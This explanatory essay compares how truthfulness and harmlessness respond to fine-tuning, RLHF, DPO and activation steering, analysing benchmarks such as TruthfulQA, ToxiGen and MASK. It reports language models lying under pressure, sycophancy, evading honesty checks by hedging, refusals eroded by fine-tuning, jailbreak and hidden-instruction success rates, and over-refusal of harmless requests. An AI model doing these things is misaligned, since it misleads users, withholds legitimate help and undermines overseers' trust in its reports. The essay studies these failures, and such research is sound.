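# Whether Truthfulness and Harmlessness Respond Differently to the Same Training Methods

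## Truthfulness and harmlessness as training targets

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. The companies that build these models want them to avoid falsehood and harm, and much of the field follows *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) in saying that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers often use the same training methods for honesty and harmlessness, but a method that works for one may not work for the other.

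One possible reason truthfulness and harmlessness might respond differently to the same training methods is that lies are harder to label than insults. These methods need a person or program to mark examples as good or bad. Anyone who reads an insult can mark it as one, but marking a statement as a lie requires knowing that the speaker does not believe it, which the text does not show.

### How models learn

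A model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write a reply, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Training on a huge body of text adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to raise $\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the log-probability of each actual token $x_t$ given the tokens before it. This objective has no term for truth, so if people often repeat a misconception, the model can predict their text better by repeating it too. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls the result an imitative falsehood, and one of its examples is GPT-3's answer that coughing can help stop a heart attack.

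Fine-tuning further trains a model that has finished this first stage, using a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning is a variant in which the model writes its own replies, a scoring program grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Both methods change the model's weights, so the effect persists when the model goes into use. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning as routine even for ordinary users, who use it to adapt a general model to their own field.

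Writing ideal answers is slow, and people find it easier to compare two answers. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with the better one marked. The pair is contrastive if one response has a specific wanted property and the other lacks it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected preference pairs from crowdworkers, who chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. To train on such pairs, a second model learns to give each response a score $r$, typically so that the probability of a person preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)})$. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and raises the likelihood of preferred responses relative to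 rejected ones.

A model turns its input into a prediction by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To look for a direction in this space that represents truth, a researcher can run many true and false sentences through the model, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other: $d = \bar{a}_{\text{true}} - \bar{a}_{\text{false}}$. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, can use such a direction to sort new sentences. Activation steering adds a multiple of $d$ to the activations while the model writes, to try to shift the output to match. However, $d$ may not represent truth. If the true sentences in the sample also happened to be shorter, $d$ will partly reflect sentence length.

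### Four targets and what a labeller must know

The word truthfulness covers two different demands. Factual accuracy asks whether what a model says is true of the world. Honesty asks whether what it says agrees with what it believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, wrote both as implications that must hold for every statement $S$:

$$\text{Accurate: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S) \qquad\qquad \text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

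A system with a false belief can be honest but inaccurate. Terminology varies between papers. Evans and colleagues use "truthful" for factual accuracy alone, while other researchers use "accuracy" for whether the model's beliefs are true, regardless of what it says.

A checker needs to know the relevant facts about the world to label whether an answer is accurate, but does not need to look inside the model. Lin and colleagues, for instance, supply a source and a set of true and false reference answers for each of their questions.

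Measuring a model's honesty requires knowing what the model believes, and researchers have no agreed way to find that out. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is not being pushed to lie. They ask about a proposition three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions, and compare the result with what the model says under a prompt that gives it a reason to deceive. If the neutral answers conflict, they record no belief and count no lie. This method separates honesty from knowledge. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accurate beliefs and −0.60 with honesty. But the method still infers belief from behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a prompt meant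 to provoke a lie may change what the model believes, in which case its false answer is honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

Harmlessness also covers two demands. The first, avoiding toxicity, concerns wording. The usual definition comes from Google's Perspective API, a widely used classifier, and counts rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language as toxic if it is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes how the classifier's makers turned this definition into a measurement by asking people whether a given text was toxic. Raters can answer that question from the text alone, and sometimes they are shown nothing else. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a study by Yue and Vance (2026), crowdworkers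 labelled news comments without seeing the earlier comment that each was replying to.

Refusal concerns what a model agrees to do. A labeller needs to see the request as well as the reply, since "I can't help with that" is the right answer to a request for a bomb recipe but not to one for a cake recipe. Fraser and colleagues gave their models 440 unsafe instructions and used a judge model to decide whether each reply gave substantial help. For the hate-speech requests, they also scored the replies for toxicity with Perspective. As they fine-tuned a small Llama model, it fulfilled more of the unsafe instructions, while the average toxicity of its hate-speech replies changed comparatively little.

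Toxicity and refusal are surface-form targets because a reader can assign the label from the prompt and response alone. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a clear example from OpenAI, in which the reward for a response is helpfulness times safety, $r = h \cdot s$, and both scores come from models that grade only the prompt and the final answer. Honesty is a belief-dependent target because its label depends on what the model believes. Factual accuracy fits neither category because its label depends on facts outside the text, which a checker can look up without examining the model's internals.

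### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks, "How many of my father's heart tablets would be too many?"

| Answer | Factual accuracy | Honesty | Toxicity | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning:** "More than his prescribed dose can be dangerous. If he has taken extra, call for emergency help now." The model believes this. | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Mistake:** "There is no such number. The body gets rid of any extra." The model believes this. | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
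| **Lie:** "There is no such number. The body gets rid of any extra." The model believes the opposite. | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| **Lethal dose:** the number of tablets that would kill him. It is correct and the model believes it. | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail, if the user means harm |

The toxicity column is easy to fill in because all four answers are civil. A pharmacist who knows nothing about language models could fill in the column for factual accuracy. For refusal, a labeller has to read the question and whatever else the user has written, because a worried son and a poisoner might ask in the same words. Nobody could fill in the honesty column from the transcript, because the mistake and the lie are worded identically. If the two were equally common, a classifier given only the text could do no better than chance at distinguishing them, however much data it had. *Representation Engineering*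 (2023) also distinguishes capability failures from dishonesty, and notes that evaluations which check only correctness cannot separate the two.

The table simplifies the problem. Checking only whether the model should have refused would not catch the mistake about the father's medication, even though it might kill him, and a labeller would need to know some pharmacology to notice it.

### Where the division leaks

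Harm often depends on the user's intent, which a model can't observe directly. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model was asked in technical terms for the current, battery and wiring that would ignite a pyrotechnic compound from 25 metres away, and it gave the full calculation. When the request began by asking how to light the compound at a distance, o3 refused, although the information sought was the same. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with 115 tasks, each in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, so that the right response changes while the task stays the same. On the ambiguous versions, small changes of wording often moved models from safe to unsafe replies.

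Judging harmlessness can also require subject knowledge. Uppaal and colleagues found that replies limited to generalities were still unsafe surprisingly often, because they could expose a mechanism or a weak point. Under OpenAI's revised policy, the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, which nobody can judge without knowing what the barrier is. Even toxicity judgments, the simplest case, vary with the rater's culture and the context the rater infers, as *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) acknowledges. A harmlessness label can therefore depend on many facts about the user, the audience or the world that are not in the text, but it does not depend on what the model believes.

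A model can imitate truthfulness on the surface by declining to answer. Lin and colleagues define an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that says "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. They therefore score informativeness as well. The rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) likewise mark "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative. When the method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) steered a model toward truth, its reply changed from "I only lie when I can get away with it" to "I have no comment", which counts as an improvement in truthfulness but not necessarily in honesty. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that the most widely accepted definitions of honesty combine self-knowledge with self-expression. By that standard, a model that has an answer and declines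 to give it has not been fully honest.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) compared responses that models wrote when instructed to be honest with those they wrote when instructed to be helpful. The honesty instruction raised the odds of a "not X but Y" construction by about a third. This suggests that models can take "be honest" partly as an instruction about style, but it doesn't establish what honesty training does, because the models were from 2023 and were only prompted to be honest. Style can also predict whether an answer is labeled true. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) sorted true from false answers in TruthfulQA with 68.9% accuracy from six features, such as negation, hedging and length, without using the questions.

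Researchers often train honesty with surface labels because beliefs are hard to measure. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) explicitly assumes that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely making something up than reporting a false belief. That may be reasonable for trivia, but it means the training labels track correct answers rather than beliefs, even though the target is still called honesty. Anyone applying the distinction should rely more on the label used in training than on the paper's name for the target.

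Some researchers have expected honesty to be the easier target. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* argued that honesty is more objective than harmlessness, so more of the training might need no human input. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "harmful" as they saw fit. Both points are compatible with the distinction between surface-form and belief-dependent targets. People can disagree about whether a visible insult is harmful, and there may be a fact about whether a model believes a sentence even though nobody can yet check it.

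### Three predictions and their rivals

If the targets differ because some labels are visible in the text and others are not, models should learn surface-form targets from fewer examples or with a smaller change to the weights, because the prompt and response contain everything needed to predict the label. With honesty, the same sentence can have opposite labels, and a model trained on text alone will learn whichever visible feature best separates the examples.

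The hypothesis also predicts that the two kinds of target should generalize in different patterns, but it is too vague to predict which will generalize further. A model that has learned to avoid harmful-looking text should do well when harm looks familiar and badly when a harmful request is disguised. A model that has learned to report its beliefs could in principle do so on any topic, but one that has only learned to sound truthful should improve only on topics and formats close to those in its training.

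Surface-form targets should also be harder to fake. A model has to write civil text to pass a toxicity filter, and civil text is the goal, but it can pass an honesty check by hedging or saying nothing. Evans and colleagues add that if training rewards a model both for stating a falsehood and for saying what it believes, the model may come to believe the falsehood. The prediction that surface-form targets are harder to fake is more secure for single replies than for a model's dispositions, since a model could be civil in tests and abusive elsewhere.

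Other explanations, such as data quality, could produce the same gaps. Bai and colleagues collected a separate dataset for harmlessness, whereas honesty appeared only in the instruction to choose the "more helpful and honest" reply. They thought that techniques other than pure human feedback might suit honesty better. If honesty improved less under such training, the lack of dedicated data would explain it without any appeal to beliefs. Unequal data can also favour honesty, since the harmlessness data was flawed too. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply at each turn, and the conversations got worse as they went on.

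Differences in how much the two targets improve may often reflect headroom, the distance between a model's starting score and a perfect one. The best model that Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of their questions, which left 42 points to gain, while a model that already refuses 95% of harmful requests can gain only 5. Comparing raw gains between the two would be a poor way to judge how easily models learn either target. The usable headroom can also be smaller than the distance to a perfect score, since the human baseline on those questions was 94%.

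The metrics may also be at fault. Yue and Vance found that the model Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic comments that did not contain the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. If that model served as the judge, training could lower measured toxicity just by making replies less direct. Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so later toxicity scores will have to come from other tools.

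The last rival explanation is that the two targets differ little and models learn both shallowly. Smith and colleagues note that some models may reason carefully about what to refuse while others have simply learned to refuse in response to a trigger. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on general question-and-answer data that contained no safety-related questions, and in every case the models then complied with substantially more unsafe requests. When they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, the increase was far smaller, which suggests that the unfamiliar content of the data mattered more than the mechanics of fine-tuning. If refusal is that easy to undo, there is no particular reason to think models learn a surface-form target more deeply, and honesty training should be about as easy to undo.

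## How to compare the two targets fairly

Differences in data, metrics and room for improvement can each make one target look easier to train than the other, so a fair comparison has to keep them as equal as possible. In the cleanest design, a researcher trains two copies of one base model, one for truthfulness and the other for harmlessness, with the same algorithm, number of examples and number of training steps. The researcher then scores the original and both copies on both targets and on ordinary tasks such as exam questions or coding. The ordinary tasks are needed because a copy that had stopped answering would say nothing false or harmful, and so would look like a success on the two targets alone.

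Matching the data is the hardest part. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used Inference-Time Intervention to steer the model Llama 3 8B toward each target. They derived the truth direction from half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other half. They derived the harmlessness direction from one dataset and tested it on malicious prompts from another, which is usually harder. Safe replies still rose from 74.0% to 79.1%, while the score for true and informative answers fell from 68.9% to 68.1%. The mismatch in data favoured truthfulness, so it probably doesn't explain why only the harmlessness score improved.

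A second design avoids the matching problem by training one model on general data and measuring both targets. But the data may contain far more examples relevant to one target than to the other.

Either design should also test what a plain instruction achieves. When Ren and colleagues told Llama 2 7B to be honest, its honesty score rose by 12.2 points, compared with 6.6 points when they modified its internal representations instead. On the 13B model, modifying the representations raised the score more than the instruction did. If training does no better than an instruction, it may only have made the model behave as if it had been given that instruction.

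### The share of headroom closed

To compare gains from different starting scores, divide each gain by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{1-\text{before}}\ \text{ if the score should rise,}\qquad \frac{\text{before}-\text{after}}{\text{before}}\ \text{ if the rate should fall.}$$

Both formulas give the net fraction of the original failures that training removed. Training that raises truthfulness from 60% to 80% removes half the failures, as does training that cuts compliance with harmful requests from 10% to 5%. Zero means no change, and a negative fraction means that training increased failures. SteeringSafety, a benchmark for activation steering, also accounts for headroom.

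Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, provide the data for a worked example. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on 12 public datasets of instructions and replies, and on two mixtures of those datasets, then tested each trained model for both toxicity and truthfulness. The base model, the algorithm and the training data are therefore the same for both targets.

One of the datasets, Open Assistant, contains about 35,000 crowdsourced conversations. Training the 13B model on it cut toxic replies on the ToxiGen benchmark from 82.6% to 5.2%, which is (82.6 − 5.2)/82.6, or 94%, of the possible improvement. True and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 23.6% to 48.6%, which is (48.6 − 23.6)/(100 − 23.6), or 33%, of the possible improvement. The 7B model achieved 54% of the possible improvement on ToxiGen and 20% on TruthfulQA.

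The main results table swaps the two models' starting scores on TruthfulQA. It lists 23.6% for the 13B model and 26.2% for the 7B model, while the detailed table lists the reverse. The detailed table also shows that the 13B model gave informative answers to 95.1% of questions and truthful answers to 30.8%. At least 25.9% of its answers must therefore be both, which rules out a score of 23.6%. With the corrected starting scores, the TruthfulQA shares are 30% at 13B and 23% at 7B, so the gap between the targets remains.

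The gap depends heavily on the training data. These are the shares for the 13B model with seven of the 14 training sets, using the corrected starting score:

| Training data | Toxicity headroom closed | TruthfulQA headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT4-Alpaca (answers by GPT-4) | 99% | 41% |
| ShareGPT (users' chatbot conversations) | 97% | 46% |
| Open Assistant (crowdsourced conversations) | 94% | 30% |
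| CoT (worked reasoning) | 47% | 13% |
| Mixture of four human-written sets | 7% | 8% |
| Dolly (written by a company's employees) | 4% | 9% |
| Code-Alpaca (programming tasks) | −11% | 1% |

Training closed the toxicity gap more than the truthfulness gap with 10 of the 14 training sets. With the other four, it either barely reduced toxicity or increased it. Someone who used the same model and algorithm but trained only on Dolly would have concluded that truthfulness was the easier target.

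The Open Assistant model passes most of the usefulness checks. A GPT-4 judge preferred its replies to those of an older OpenAI model 58% of the time, and its score on a general-knowledge exam rose by a point. But its score on a multilingual reading test fell from 43.2 to 33.4. The base model has no win rate for comparison because it could hardly follow instructions.

The 94% figure is also less reliable than it looks because the researchers prompted the trained and untrained models differently. They gave the untrained model the raw ToxiGen prompt and scored its text up to the first line break, but they put the same prompt into a chat template for the trained models and asked them to complete it. Some of the drop may come from this change in format. Average toxicity can also fall while toxicity toward a particular group rises. At 7B, Open Assistant training cut overall toxicity by more than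 half, but the share of toxic replies to prompts about Jewish people rose from 91.2% to 95.2%.

### What the share can and cannot show

Dividing each gain by the room left for improvement removes the arithmetic advantage of a low starting score, but it doesn't make the remaining failures equally hard to fix. If training corrects the easy failures first, a model that starts at 90% has mostly hard ones left, and fixing half of them may be harder than fixing half the failures of a model that starts at 20%.

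The formula also assumes that a model could reach a perfect score. GPT-4 scored 82.3% on TruthfulQA in the LLaMA study. If we use that score as the ceiling, Open Assistant closed 40% of the truthfulness headroom instead of 30%. That is still far below the toxicity figure, so the choice of ceiling doesn't explain the gap between the two targets here, but it could explain a smaller one.

The share of headroom closed becomes erratic when a model starts close to perfect. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that compliance with one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) fell from 0.73% in Grok 4.5 to 0.04% in Grok 4.6. This drop of less than one percentage point closed 95% of the headroom, about as much as Open Assistant did. On another set, StrongREJECT, compliance rose from 1.5% to 3.9%, a share of −160%. Comparisons of shares should therefore include the raw rates.

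The share of headroom closed can also vary widely within one target. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the rate of lying under pressure fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20, which closes 37% of the headroom. The share was 43% on one sycophancy test and only 3% on another. If two measures of sycophancy can differ by 40 points, a similar gap between one truthfulness benchmark and one harmlessness benchmark is weak evidence that the targets themselves differ.

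A share also doesn't show what caused a gap. The LLaMA result fits the idea that models learn surface-form targets more easily, but it also fits the simpler explanation that some of the data contained many refusals and few corrections of common misconceptions. The result also provides little evidence about honesty, since TruthfulQA mainly measures factual accuracy.

### Four common measures and how they mislead

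**TruthfulQA** consists of about 800 questions that can lead a model to repeat a popular misconception. Most studies train two classifiers to judge the answers, one for truth and one for informativeness, and report how often an answer passes both. The truth score alone would be a misleading way to compare the LLaMA models trained on ShareGPT. The 30B version was truthful more often than the 13B version (81.4% vs. 68.5%), but it gave fewer informative answers, so its combined score was lower (52.5% vs. 60.0%).

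Steering can have the same effect. *IDEEA* tests Inference-Time Intervention on Llama 2 7B. The truth score rose from 93.7% to 95.7%, closing 32% of the headroom, but informative answers fell from 63.0% to 54.9%. The combined score fell from 56.7% to 50.9%, a change of −13% of its headroom.

The paper's table shows that refusals fell from 36.5% of the unsteered model's answers to 31% of the steered model's, although the text describes a rise. Other uninformative answers rose from 0.5% to 14.5%, so a researcher who counted only refusals would have missed the loss of informativeness. The result is weak evidence against the method, because the changes in the truth and combined scores are about as large as the variation between test splits, and the same intervention raised the combined score on four of the other five models.

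TruthfulQA also measures knowledge. Ren and colleagues note that scores fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more misconceptions, then rose as models grew further. A method that increases a model's knowledge can raise its score without making it more likely to state what it believes.

**RealToxicityPrompts** contains about 100,000 sentence openings from web text. In the standard test, the model continues each opening 25 times, the Perspective classifier scores each continuation, and researchers average the highest toxicity score from each opening. More attempts tend to raise this average because they give the model more chances to write something toxic. Perspective's mistakes also affect the result. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found that human raters often disagreed with high automatic scores after strong detoxification. Scores from the tools that replace Perspective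 may not be comparable with Perspective's scores.

**ToxiGen** focuses on hateful statements about particular groups, including statements that imply hatred without using slurs. The LLaMA study used 500 prompts for each of 14 groups and scored the output with a classifier trained for the purpose. The prompts were all designed to elicit toxic text, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model is toxic in ordinary use. A refusal and a civil reply both count as non-toxic. After training on a mixture that included replies from OpenAI's models, the 13B LLaMA was toxic 0.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% for GPT-4 and 27.7% for ChatGPT. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspect that their models had overfitted to refusal and would decline anything moderately toxic.

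**Attack success rate** is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, so it depends on which requests the tester chooses. Grok 4.20 complied with 0% of harmful requests in ordinary chat. In tests where it acted as an agent, it complied with 30% of explicitly malicious tasks, and instructions hidden in the material it was handling succeeded 33% of the time. The rate can also depend on software around the model. xAI tests Grok 4.6 with its production safeguards, which include separate filters on some services, so a low rate doesn't establish that training changed the model itself.

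A model can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request or by failing to produce usable replies. The judge in *IDEEA* therefore has three labels, and it must check whether a reply is invalid (looping, empty or off-topic) before labelling it safe. Without an invalid label, a study could count gibberish as a success of harmlessness training. A study also needs a set of harmless requests to measure how many the trained model now refuses.

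### Measuring honesty with MASK

None of these four measures tests honesty. MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, is meant to test it by comparing a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure. It has 1,500 examples, 500 of them private. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A human-written prompt applies the pressure, for example by requesting a press statement that would read better with the wrong figure.

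A judge model reduces each reply to a definite answer so that a program can make the comparison. The program also checks the neutral answer against the facts to give a separate accuracy score. The automated process agreed with the researchers' hand labels 86.4% of the time on 150 examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure, and its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

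Among the models for which the paper lists lie rates, Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0% of the examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, on 26.6%. Part of the negative correlation between training compute and honesty may come from the scoring. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasive answers raise the score, and so do cases where the model has no consistent belief. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so their scores benefit less from such cases.

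Evasions and missing beliefs, which don't count as lies, together make up about 25–35% of responses on Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses the 500 private examples. In another 27% of the examples, the relevant facts are in the prompt, and the benchmark counts the model as believing them without testing whether it does. Someone using MASK to evaluate honesty training should report lies, honest answers and evasions separately, because training could raise the score by turning lies into evasions.

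Scores also depend on the model's settings. On the leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72% normally and 82% when it reasons before answering, a bigger difference than some training methods produce. So the scores before and after training need to come from the same setting.

Several 2026 models do much better than those in the original study. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Grok 4.20 lied under pressure 27% of the time on a modified version of MASK, which corresponds to a score of 73%. xAI says it may have improved on Grok 4 because it follows instructions better, which would make the gain as much one of obedience as of honesty.

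Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 have dishonesty rates of 0.67% and 1.90% on a version of MASK that xAI calls MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. That correction is reasonable, since an actor reading a false line isn't lying. But because the rule changed, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27% reflects a change in the models.

Scale no longer predicts honesty as well as it seemed to in 2025. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes new tests of seven models. Most fit the earlier relationship between scale and honesty, but two of the most accurate models were far more honest than their training compute would predict.

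## Preference tuning with DPO and human feedback

Fine-tuning on good replies gives a model only examples to imitate, while preference tuning also gives it examples to avoid. DPO is useful for comparing truthfulness and harmlessness because its formula is the same whether the pairs concern facts or insults, so any difference in the outcome must come from the pairs, the model or the test.

### The loss and one update

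Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn a high reward $r$, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the known solution to that problem. The ideal model takes the starting model's probability for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

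$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\quad\Rightarrow\quad r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, which is why DPO needs no separate reward model. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l\big),\qquad \rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

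Here $w$ marks the preferred response, $y_w$, and $l$ the rejected one, $y_l$. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before DPO began. The ratio $\rho$ measures how much more or less likely training has made a response. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference into a probability, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

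Training moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad \hat r=\beta\log\rho$$

The bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could start producing bad text without this factor.

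For example, the prompt might be "The driver who cut me off was", with "in a hurry" as the preferred ending and "a worthless idiot" as the rejected one. Before training, the model and its frozen copy assign the same probabilities to these endings, say 0.010 and 0.020. Both ratios therefore equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5=0.693$. If one update, much larger than a real one, raised the preferred ending to 0.012 and lowered the rejected one to 0.010, then with $\beta=0.1$ the expression inside $\sigma$ would become $0.1\times(\log 1.2-\log 0.5)=0.0875$. The loss would fall to 0.650, and the weighting factor for the next update would fall from 0.50 to 0.48.

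A second pair could use the prompt "Yo-Yo Ma was born in", with "Paris" preferred and "Boston" rejected. If the probabilities start and end at the same values as they did for the pair about manners, every number in the calculation is the same. The loss has no term for whether a pair is about manners or truth.

The difference between harmlessness and truthfulness appears as updates add up over thousands of preference pairs. Insulting words appear often in rejected responses and seldom in preferred ones, so the updates consistently lower their probability. A pair that rejects "Boston" as Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace would lower that word's probability, but a pair that prefers it as Benjamin Franklin's would raise it again, so the effects on the word roughly cancel. The model is left to learn either the single fact about Ma or something that true responses share across many pairs.

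That shared feature could be agreement with what the model already knows, as a developer would hope, or something that only correlates with it. If the false responses in a dataset tend to be longer or give more exact dates, the model can lower its loss by writing shorter and vaguer text. The toxic pair also has such correlates, but the model can tell its two responses apart by their wording alone.

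The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it falls even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops further. This does little harm in the first pair, because there are many other civil ways to end the sentence. But if the model stops naming either Paris or Boston, it no longer gives the true answer.

### General preferences improved neither toxicity nor truthfulness

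Most preference data isn't specifically about toxicity or truth. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested how such data affects toxicity and truthfulness. They trained four models (Pythia at 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B) on about 100,000 examples from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model to imitate the preferred replies. They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with DPO and another with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model.

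Toxicity barely changed. On about 1,200 of the harder openings from RealToxicityPrompts, with five continuations each, changes in the score were within the margin of error. Results were similar with other openings and system prompts. Truthfulness got worse in every model, with accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA falling by an average of 25%. That figure is probably relative to the starting score, not a drop of 25 percentage points, because the paper's matching figure for ethics, a 31% improvement, is relative to the starting error.

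The dataset explains the toxicity result. Li and colleagues ran Perspective on the training replies and found that 5.7% of the preferred ones scored above 0.5, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. In one example, a user asks for bad words to say, and the preferred reply lists some. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate such replies, and toxicity rose slightly at that stage. DPO and PPO then lowered it by about the same amount, because the rejected reply in a pair was usually the more toxic one.

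Toxicity was not easy to change through training on this dataset, even though anyone can recognise toxic wording. The labels recorded which reply people preferred, which was only loosely related to toxicity. Even when a training target is defined by wording, the data still has to isolate that wording.

Most of the drop in truthfulness also came from supervised fine-tuning rather than from the preference comparison. Li and colleagues estimated each training example's contribution with influence functions, which approximate how a model's loss would change if one example counted for more. For the largest Pythia model, a small number of examples accounted for most of fine-tuning's effect on truthfulness. One example that may have contributed is a question about the best-selling candy in the US, where the preferred reply doesn't answer and suggests that the user might be more interested in a kind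 of candy.

Part of the drop might also come from the test format. The models had to repeat the correct option from a list, and a reply that repeated none of the options counted as a failure. The untrained models followed this format 92–100% of the time, but the paper doesn't report how often the trained ones did. A model that had learned to chat might have lost points by answering in its own words.

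Only the ethics score improved. Li and colleagues described 983 immoral actions and asked the models whether each was morally wrong, so the correct answer was always "yes". The models missed 56.8% of them before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, which are relative reductions of 33% and 29%. But in a separate bias test, the models' agreement with offensive stereotypes rose from below 40% to above 80%. A model that had simply become more inclined to say yes would produce both results, so the ethics score is weak evidence that the models had learned to recognise wrongdoing.

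### What DPO changes when the pairs isolate toxicity

Purpose-built pairs give a very different result. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made 24,576 pairs for GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Each prompt was a sentence from Wikipedia, and the preferred continuation was the model's own most likely one. For the rejected continuation, they steered the model toward toxic text with a toxicity probe trained on 561,808 labelled comments. The two continuations therefore differed along a direction the model already represented, which is about as favourable as training data can be.

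Training converged after about 6,000 preference pairs. Average toxicity on the 1,199 hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, a 54% reduction, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text worsened only slightly.

The weights hardly moved. To see how that could be enough, it helps to know that each layer of the network contains thousands of neurons, and that each neuron has two vectors. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly the neuron responds to the current activations $x$, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to them:

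$$\text{output}=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

Lee and colleagues identified value vectors that pointed in the same direction as their probe, many of which promoted swear words and insults. DPO barely changed these vectors or any other part of the network, and cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.99. But tiny changes across the earlier layers added up to a shift in $x$, so the toxic neurons activated less often. To test this explanation, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO.

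Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. DPO closed between 50% and 62% of the toxicity headroom on each. They then took the models from before DPO and set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. This reproduced 24% of the improvement in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two, but it should have reproduced most of the improvement if quieter toxic neurons were the whole explanation.

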